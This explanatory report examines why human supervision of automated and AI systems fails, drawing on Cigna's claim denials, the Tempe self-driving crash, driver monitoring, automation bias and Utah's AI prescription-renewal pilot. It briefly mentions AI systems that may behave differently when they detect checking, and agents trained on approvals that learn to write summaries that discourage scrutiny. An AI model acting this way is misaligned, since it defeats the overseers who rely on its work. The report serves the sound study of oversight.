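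These points don't show that the doctors caught the wrong denials, though they do suggest that a wrong denial often did limited harm and that a simple coding rule may be right most of the time. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference, because people can also approve a lookup table's output without reading it. Neither side has published the catch rate, and successful appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

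Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. In March 2025 the judge, Dale Drozd, dismissed their claim that Cigna owed them the benefits but let part of the case proceed. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the algorithms. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to decide only whether the patients' claims were plausible.

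Two of the six named plaintiffs remained by late August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it may be some time before a court decides how long the doctors really spent.

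### Attention

Supervisors with plenty of time can still miss an error if they aren't watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

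| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle, and it never correctly predicted her path. |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a crash was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking merely to soften a crash and relied on the driver to take over. |
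| About 1 | The driver looked up. |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer. |

The driver told NTSB investigators that she was monitoring the system's display and that her phones were not in use. The board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience.

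However, the board also described such long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The driver was on her second lap of a fixed test route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Uber had done little to keep its drivers alert. It had cameras facing them but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months earlier the company had also cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one. Uber's software also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

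According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said Volvo's braking was not compatible with Uber's own system at the time, and acknowledged that they had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job was. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. It told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

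The crash illustrates a limit on any supervisor who has to step in while a system is running. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which the harm becomes irreversible. Supervision can work only if

noticing + deciding + acting < intervention window

In Tempe, the car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and would have needed roughly 29 metres to stop under hard braking. Its sensors detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away. A driver who saw her at that moment could have taken up to four seconds to react and still stopped in time, although at night a person might have seen her later than the sensors did. At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system depended on the driver to act, the car was only about 24 metres away. Even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped it in time, though she might have swerved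 or slowed down.

The same calculation applies to software, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. It is often easier to give people more time to intervene than to make them react faster. Railway now does this by delaying deletions for 48 hours, and holding large payments overnight would have the same effect.

### Monitoring the driver

Some carmakers now use cameras to check that drivers are supervising. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, and a camera tracks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars in this mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

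BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for more than five seconds. A car at 75 mph travels about 170 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could spend the whole journey looking at a screen for four seconds at a time, glancing up in between, without getting a warning. The camera also couldn't tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in line with the road.

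This mattered because the cars had trouble with the same hazard that the drivers missed, stationary vehicles. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for them above 65 mph, since false alarms could make a car brake suddenly in traffic. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current emergency braking systems to respond in such conditions either. Its manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but the monitoring was not good enough to ensure that they did. In the Philadelphia crash, though, the driver was also drunk and about 27 mph over the speed limit.

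The NTSB asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up. It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require monitoring that keeps drivers engaged, because the United States has no performance standard for these systems. The safety rating programmes of Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already have stricter tests.

Tesla faces a similar dispute over its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, reports that the regulator, NHTSA, has expanded an investigation to 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The investigation initially concerned how the software performs in poor visibility. NHTSA is also concerned that Tesla encourages drivers to rely on the software too much, citing a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver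 attention".

Tesla's *Article 39* describes exemptions the company has requested from international rules on driver assistance. One would let the software stop asking drivers on highways to put their hands on the wheel, provided it can monitor them visually. Tesla argues that the rules hold back a system that makes roads safer. The Ford crashes suggest that regulators should first check whether the camera measures attention or only the direction of the driver's face.

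### Skill

Someone watching closely may still trust the machine over what they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

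When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones, and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. They had the image in front of them, so lack of information can't explain the result.

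Wrong suggestions were much more common in this experiment than they would be from a good product. That could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where an error may come after hundreds of correct suggestions. But they may also have been less careful than at work, because no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The EDPS, which cites the experiment, suggests showing how confident the system is and teaching radiologists its strengths and weaknesses. Confidence scores will help only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

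The problem occurs in aviation as well as medicine. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when automation missed a problem or gave a wrong prompt, even though they could have checked the information themselves.

Supervisors also need to understand the particular system they supervise. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The pilots were skilled at flying, but the EDPS recounts that they had too little training and information about this software, and hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

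Supervisors who have the right skills may lose them when a machine takes over the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

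The study was observational, so the cause is uncertain. Nobody assigned patients or doctors to the two periods at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became busier, with the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were rushed. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and provides little evidence about the effects of years of use or about people who learn the job with AI from the start. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to, but different from, how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

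Still, the mechanism is plausible, and an organisation can take precautions without waiting for a better study. The World Economic Forum's article, an opinion piece, gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. A hospital that records its doctors' unaided results during such practice would also see any decline and could investigate the cause.

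### Authority

Sometimes a supervisor sees an error and lets it through because refusing would cause them too much trouble personally. Quotas are a common reason. Suppose a supervisor must finish 140 cases a day at three minutes each, and an override takes fifteen minutes because it requires a phone call and a written explanation. Five overrides add an hour to the day's work, which is enough time for 20 cases. The supervisor can miss the target, stay late, or override less often.

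Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. A later ProPublica report, republished by the physicians' organisation PNHP, says Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes per case for treatments that need approval in advance. Day, a Cigna reviewer, recalled medical directors telling her that they couldn't do good work in that time. Cigna says it gives medical directors no incentive to deny claims. Even if that is true, a speed target still favours the quickest decision, which in PxDx was to accept the denial.

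Fear of blame can have the same effect. The EDPS notes that supervisors may hesitate to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right. If a nurse overrides a system's advice and the patient gets worse, the decision was clearly the nurse's, whereas colleagues may see following bad advice as a reasonable mistake. A cautious nurse who is 60% sure that the system is wrong might therefore still follow it. Having to file a report on each override makes this more likely.

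A supervisor may also take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

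The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits Elish's argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the NTSB found that she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The argument applies better to the design of her job. Uber gave her a monotonous task, removed her colleague and the car's own safeguards, and rarely checked how she was coping. Some driver was likely to fail at that job eventually.

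An organisation benefits from this arrangement if it can name a responsible person without paying for real supervision. To check for this, one can ask what the supervisor could have changed on the day of the failure and who decided everything else.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities that supervision requires, which it summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of the three researchers had previously opposed fully autonomous agents.

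Their argument begins with the supervisor's workload. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People develop approval fatigue and start taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also practise the underlying work less. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

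Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could affect the agents too. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries that discourage checking, which would make supervision even worse. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who treats approvals as a sign of quality, but they present it as a possible feedback loop and do not demonstrate it in a real product.

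They recommend six groups of remedies:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own view before they see the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention for important choices. An agent might finish a unit of work and present all the changes together.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
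- Training covers typical errors and signs of fatigue, and includes regular work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling measures include enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks.
- Role design gives the job to someone competent who does not benefit from approving and who has no output target that discourages careful review.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and they call for others to evaluate them. They came up with two of the monitoring methods themselves. One tracks whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing gets more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

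Two other remedies have some support from studies in different settings. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people in a flight simulation noticed more automation failures after a short period of doing the task by hand. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance, but participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. A company that judges its tools by user satisfaction might therefore remove the features that most reduce overreliance.

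The remedies also have drawbacks. If writing down an independent view adds two minutes to a three-minute review, a supervisor can handle 84 cases a day instead of 140. Mitchell and colleagues warn that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. Supervisors who know short reviews count against them can also leave the window open longer.

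One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users of a search engine evaluate results, whereas users of an agent must follow and authorise a series of actions as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often suggests some adaptation, although few of those interruptions seem to concern dangerous actions.

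Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and don't help a supervisor whose shift is too long. A third objection is that supervision will matter less as agents become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliable alignment, and that training on users' preferences may not produce it if users prefer agents that are pleasant and easy to approve.

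The evidence for their main claim is uneven. Decades of research on aviation and other automation support the general pattern, and Anthropic's experiment with testers is consistent with it. Much of their evidence about agents consists of people's own accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous post on Reddit. It is well established that people supervise reliable automation badly, but much less certain whether supervising agents makes them permanently worse at it, or how quickly that would happen.

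### A staffing checklist

Before an organisation relies on a supervisor, it should be able to answer these questions with figures or examples from the actual job.

1. How many cases arrive on a busy day, and how long does a careful review take, including difficult ones? If the total exceeds the staff's working hours, send people fewer cases or hire more supervisors.
2. Can the supervisor see what they need to find an error? If the evidence is in a patient's file, they must be able to open the file within the time allowed.
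3. How long do noticing, deciding and acting take together, and how soon does the harm become permanent? Measure the first in a drill. If it is longer, add a delay or a limit that software enforces.
4. How long does one person watch without a break, and who takes over? Someone should check regularly whether supervisors are paying attention, and treat a lapse first as a possible fault in the job.
5. When did the supervisor last do this work without the system, and how well? Schedule unaided practice and keep the results.
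6. Which mistakes does this particular system tend to make? The supervisor should have seen examples before starting, and new ones after each major update.
7. How much longer does an override take than an approval? Shorten it, and leave the extra time out of productivity targets.
8. What happened to the last person who overrode the system and turned out to be wrong? If they were punished for a reasonable decision, their colleagues will have noticed.
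9. Does the supervisor, or their manager, gain from approvals? If so, give the decision to someone who doesn't.
10. Who set the workload, the targets and the design of the job? Record that person's name beside the supervisor's, so that an investigation after a failure covers both.

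## Raising and lowering a system's level

Careful review takes a lot of staff time, so organisations want to do less of it once a system has proved reliable. Under earned autonomy, a person reviews every decision at first, the organisation relaxes the review when the evidence is good enough, and it restores the review if the system fails. Several sources in the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommend this kind of graduated autonomy. Deciding what evidence is good enough is harder, and Utah has had to do so for software that renews prescriptions.

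### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, the AI health company Doctronic began a pilot in which its software handles prescription renewals for Utah residents. State and federal laws don't normally allow this. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

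The software can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

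The rules for relaxing the review are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
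| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

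According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally meant to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. If 250 patients each renewed one of 190 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug on average. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from fewer than 250 patients. The new rule is much stricter. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one.

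Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. In its answers as of late November 2026, the office mentions neither a move to phase two nor an extension of the agreement, whose 12-month term ended in October. Nothing in the answers suggests that the software has yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases.

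The software escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 22 |
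| Escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated, physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

These figures are encouraging in some respects. Physicians who questioned 9% of the recommendations were probably reading at least some of them. The software also tended to err towards asking a physician, which is safer. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

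The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The second physician might have questioned some of the 655 approvals if they had reviewed those too. Doctronic could find out by sending a random sample of approvals for a second opinion.

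The second physician approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals, which suggests that some of those cases were harder to approve. If the doubts had depended only on which physician got the case, the second physician would have approved about 91%, and the combined figure would have been about 99%.

Physicians also judged the renewals on the information that the software had gathered. Suppose a patient taking an antidepressant was recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable, and doesn't mention it. The pharmacy records wouldn't show the diagnosis, so the software and both physicians could make the same mistake. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, which is only partly reassuring for the same reason.

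The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but their employer benefits from a high agreement rate. The state has started an independent review, which would address this conflict of interest but not necessarily automation bias, since an outside physician who sees the software's recommendation first may follow it too. To learn how many wrong renewals the physicians approved, the state would have to test them with seeded errors.

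### The doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It regards every refill as a clinical decision, in which a physician adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

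The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the software had to ask about the board's concerns. The state could also change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials invited the board, whose role is advisory, to examine the data with them, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

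The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, provided the physicians review properly, but a weaker defence of the later phases. In phase two, a physician who wants a lab result may ask for it after the patient has collected the medicine. If the first physician still questioned 9% of recommendations, that would happen about 65 times in every 1,000 requests. In phase three, no physician would look at most renewals.

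The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, focused on this transition in a June letter to the board. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently, and that the renewals physicians questioned are a reason to keep physicians involved. It also warned of automation bias. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the software misses important problems, makes medication errors or works worse for some groups of patients. It opposes any move to autonomous renewal until such evidence exists.

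A fair comparison must also include how people get refills now. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Other patients run out, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Comparing the software only with an attentive physician who has the full record may make it look worse than the care many patients would otherwise receive.

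The office acknowledges that this comparison is "not a complete defense" of the pilot. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant to treat. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits to weigh against these risks, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. The college therefore seems justified in demanding independent evidence before phase two, but this is not a strong reason to stop phase one, which is one way to gather that evidence.

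### What an error-free record can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could be zero, but it could also be high enough to matter. If the software makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

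*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

At a rate of 1.2%, a service that handled 50,000 renewals a year would make 600 serious errors. A clean record in phase one is therefore a good reason to try phase two, but not to stop reviewing. If physicians also found no serious errors among the next 1,000 cases, the bound for all 1,250 would fall to 0.24%, or 120 errors a year.

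The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only half, a clean record of 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%. An organisation that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't really calculate the bound, however many cases they have approved.

It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Blood-pressure tablets could make up most of the first 250 renewals, with only five for blood thinners. Five error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, so they provide almost no evidence about the drugs where a mistake might be most dangerous. The main advantage of counting each medication group separately, as Utah does, is that it avoids this problem.

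### What spot checks can find

Once a system reaches phase three, most of its errors will be in cases that nobody reads. Suppose the software makes ten serious errors in a month and physicians review a random 10% of renewals. Each error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In about one month in three, the physicians would see none of the errors. The software would have to make 22 errors in a month for them to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

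The agreement also allows a 5% sample, which would include at least one of the ten errors only 40% of the time. With 45 errors, the chance would rise to 90%. If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, a 10% sample is no better at detecting errors than a 5% sample with perfect reviewers.

Random checks are better at detecting a fault that affects many patients than one that seriously harms a few. An organisation can supplement them by reviewing every case where a mistake would be worst. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for blood thinners, and all ten errors are among those 50. A physician who reviewed every blood-thinner renewal would see all ten, with half as many reviews as a 10% sample requires. But someone has to suspect blood thinners first, so the random sample is still needed to find problems that nobody expected.

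A serious error in a 10% sample should also prompt a search of the unread cases. They probably contain about nine more serious errors for each one in the sample, and some of the affected patients may still be taking the medicine.

### Criteria for promotion

The Doctronic agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. Somebody will therefore have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when Doctronic has an interest in moving to the next phase and the state may want its pilot to succeed.

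Utah has set agreement thresholds for other pilots. Legion Health's software, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In pilots where software recommends new treatment, such as creams for acne, two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the software needs at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a situation where it must hand the case to a person.

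Doctronic's results show why the definition of agreement matters as much as the number. The first physician's 91% would fail a 95% threshold, while the combined 97% would pass it, so a company could pass or fail depending on a definition chosen after the results are known. Neither figure would meet Legion's standard, but the pilots may count disagreements differently, so this doesn't establish that Legion's software faces a stricter test in practice.

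A pass mark also has to allow for luck. Software that agrees with physicians 97% of the time in the long run would get more than 98% agreement on about 13% of batches of 250. If the company could keep trying with new batches, it would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts. The rules should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all the results together.

The office's stated policy is that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" and that pilots move on evidence rather than on schedule. This is the right approach, but it requires a benchmark that the software can miss. Making the criteria stricter later need not be a problem, as when Utah began counting by medication group. A change that makes promotion easier should require new evidence and approval from someone outside the company.

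### Demotion and expiry

An organisation should be able to lower a system's permission level faster than it raised it, because unnecessary review wastes some time while a dangerous system may harm more people every day. In Utah's new-treatment pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the software immediately goes back to full physician review. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state can demand a plan, amend the terms or end the pilot, but no event automatically restores full review.

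An organisation can also demote a system for only some of its actions, and it doesn't need to wait for an injury to do so. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding safeguards for other risky drugs. For three drugs that reduce clotting, for example, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each refill, and a physician would have to see the patient after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines, from the list. It did so in phase one, after pharmacists and physicians had raised concerns but with no report of serious harm.

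Less serious problems call for a numerical trigger. Suppose physicians check 100 random renewals each month and normally question 3% of them. They would question seven or more by chance in only about 3% of months. If the true rate rose to 10%, they would question at least seven in 88% of months, so seven would be a sensible trigger. A trigger of four would detect the change more reliably, but it would also go off in about a third of normal months, and staff would soon ignore it.

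The following rules for a prescription service are illustrative, and a service with riskier drugs would need stricter ones:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| 250 renewals in a drug group with no serious error and at least 95% agreement by the first physician | The group moves to full review afterwards |
| 1,000 more renewals with no serious error | The group moves to a random 10% sample |
| Seven or more questioned renewals in a monthly sample of 100 | The group returns to full review afterwards |
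| One serious error | The group returns to approval before each renewal until someone finds and fixes the cause |
| Twelve months without a new decision | The permission ends |

The last rule matters because people rarely remember to withdraw a permission that seems to be working. An expiry date forces someone to look at the evidence again. Under the Utah scheme, a waiver ends and the ordinary rules apply unless the office decides to extend it.

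Restoring full review also requires enough physicians to do it. If a service has grown to 10,000 renewals a month and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 830 hours a month, which is more than five full-time physicians can do. A company that has kept only enough physicians to review a 10% sample would have to delay most renewals or rush the reviews. It should decide in advance which renewals can wait and where it will find more physicians.

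### When old evidence stops counting

A record of good decisions is evidence about the version of the system that made them and the work it was doing. Doctronic's agreement anticipates regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but no clause restarts the count of reviewed cases after a major change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary that TechTarget describes. Once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without similar scrutiny.

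For example, Doctronic could reduce the overcautious escalations. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the software renewed all 87 of the overcautious escalations in every 1,000 requests, they would make up about 11% of its renewals. None of them would resemble the cases behind the 91% agreement rate, because something in each one had led the earlier version to escalate it. The software might also start approving some of the 193 requests it had been right to escalate. The state seems aware of the danger. It wrote that reducing overcaution could eventually improve access to care, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

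An update doesn't always have to send a system back to the beginning. A company can run the new version on old cases and have physicians examine those where its decision has changed. This takes little work, but it tests only part of the system, because a new version might ask patients different questions, and an old transcript can't show how they would have answered. Any change to the model or to the rules for escalation therefore still requires a period of full review on new cases, though a minor change such as correcting a spelling mistake on the payment page does not.

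A system needs new evidence for new kinds of cases, even if its software stays the same. Pavelle hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system has proved safe. A good record with tablets for high blood pressure would provide little evidence of how safely the system handles those drugs. The patients may also change, since people who try an AI prescription service in its first months may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later. The office acknowledges that it does not know how far the service's users differ from other patients.

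Finally, a system's record under review may not predict how it performs without review. During phase one, "no serious safety incidents" describes the software and the physicians together, since a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached anyone. The relevant evidence for promotion is what the software recommended before the physician intervened. Even those recommendations may change when the review ends. Patients could learn which answers get them a refill, and Doctronic's staff might pay less attention once no physician is waiting for each case. Some AI systems may also behave differently when they can detect that someone is checking their work.

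Phase two of the agreement is a sensible way to find out. The software acts first, as it would without supervision, and a physician still checks every decision. This exposes patients to some risk, which an organisation can reduce by starting with the safest drugs, issuing 30-day supplies and reviewing each renewal the same day. Checking every decision also produces far more evidence than the 10% check described in the press. If physicians review all 1,000 patients' renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.3%. If they review only 100 and find none, it could be as high as 3%.

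## Testing whether supervision works

Any estimate of a system's error rate depends on how many errors its reviewers notice, so an organisation has to test its reviewers as well as the system. The easiest tests use records the organisation already has. These tests can show that supervision is failing, but passing them doesn't show that it works.

### What records can show

Suppose a system is wrong in 3% of its proposals and its supervisor approves 97% of them. These could be exactly the right 97%, or the supervisor could be rejecting proposals at random. The override rate combines the catch rate with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct proposals that the supervisor rejects:

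override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

For every 1,000 proposals, three very different supervisors produce the same result:

| Supervisor | Wrong proposals rejected (of 30) | Correct proposals rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half of the errors | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 29 | 97% |

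The override rate is more useful when someone has independently estimated the system's error rate. A supervisor can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they reject. If 3% of the system's proposals are wrong and the supervisor rejects only 0.5% of all proposals, the supervisor catches at most a sixth of the errors. Changes over time are harder to interpret, because a falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that the supervisor has stopped reading the proposals.

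To test the time per decision, a reviewer works out the shortest time in which a competent person could read the necessary material, then counts the decisions that took less. At Cigna, a reported average of 1.2 seconds was enough to raise doubts without further testing. But a respectable average can still include many rushed decisions. If half take 10 seconds and the other half take almost six minutes, the average is three minutes. Long times are also weak evidence of care, since a supervisor can leave a case open without reading it.

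An organisation can also compare override rates by hour and by reviewer, provided cases are distributed at random across both. A rate that falls from 4% in the first hour of a shift to 1% in the last suggests fatigue. If one reviewer rejects 20 of 500 cases and another rejects 5 of 500, they are probably applying different standards, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The records can't show whose standard is better. Both comparisons are unreliable if, for example, urgent cases arrive in the evening or senior staff get the difficult ones. Similar rates don't show that supervision works, because all the reviewers may be equally inattentive.

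### Seeded errors in airport screening

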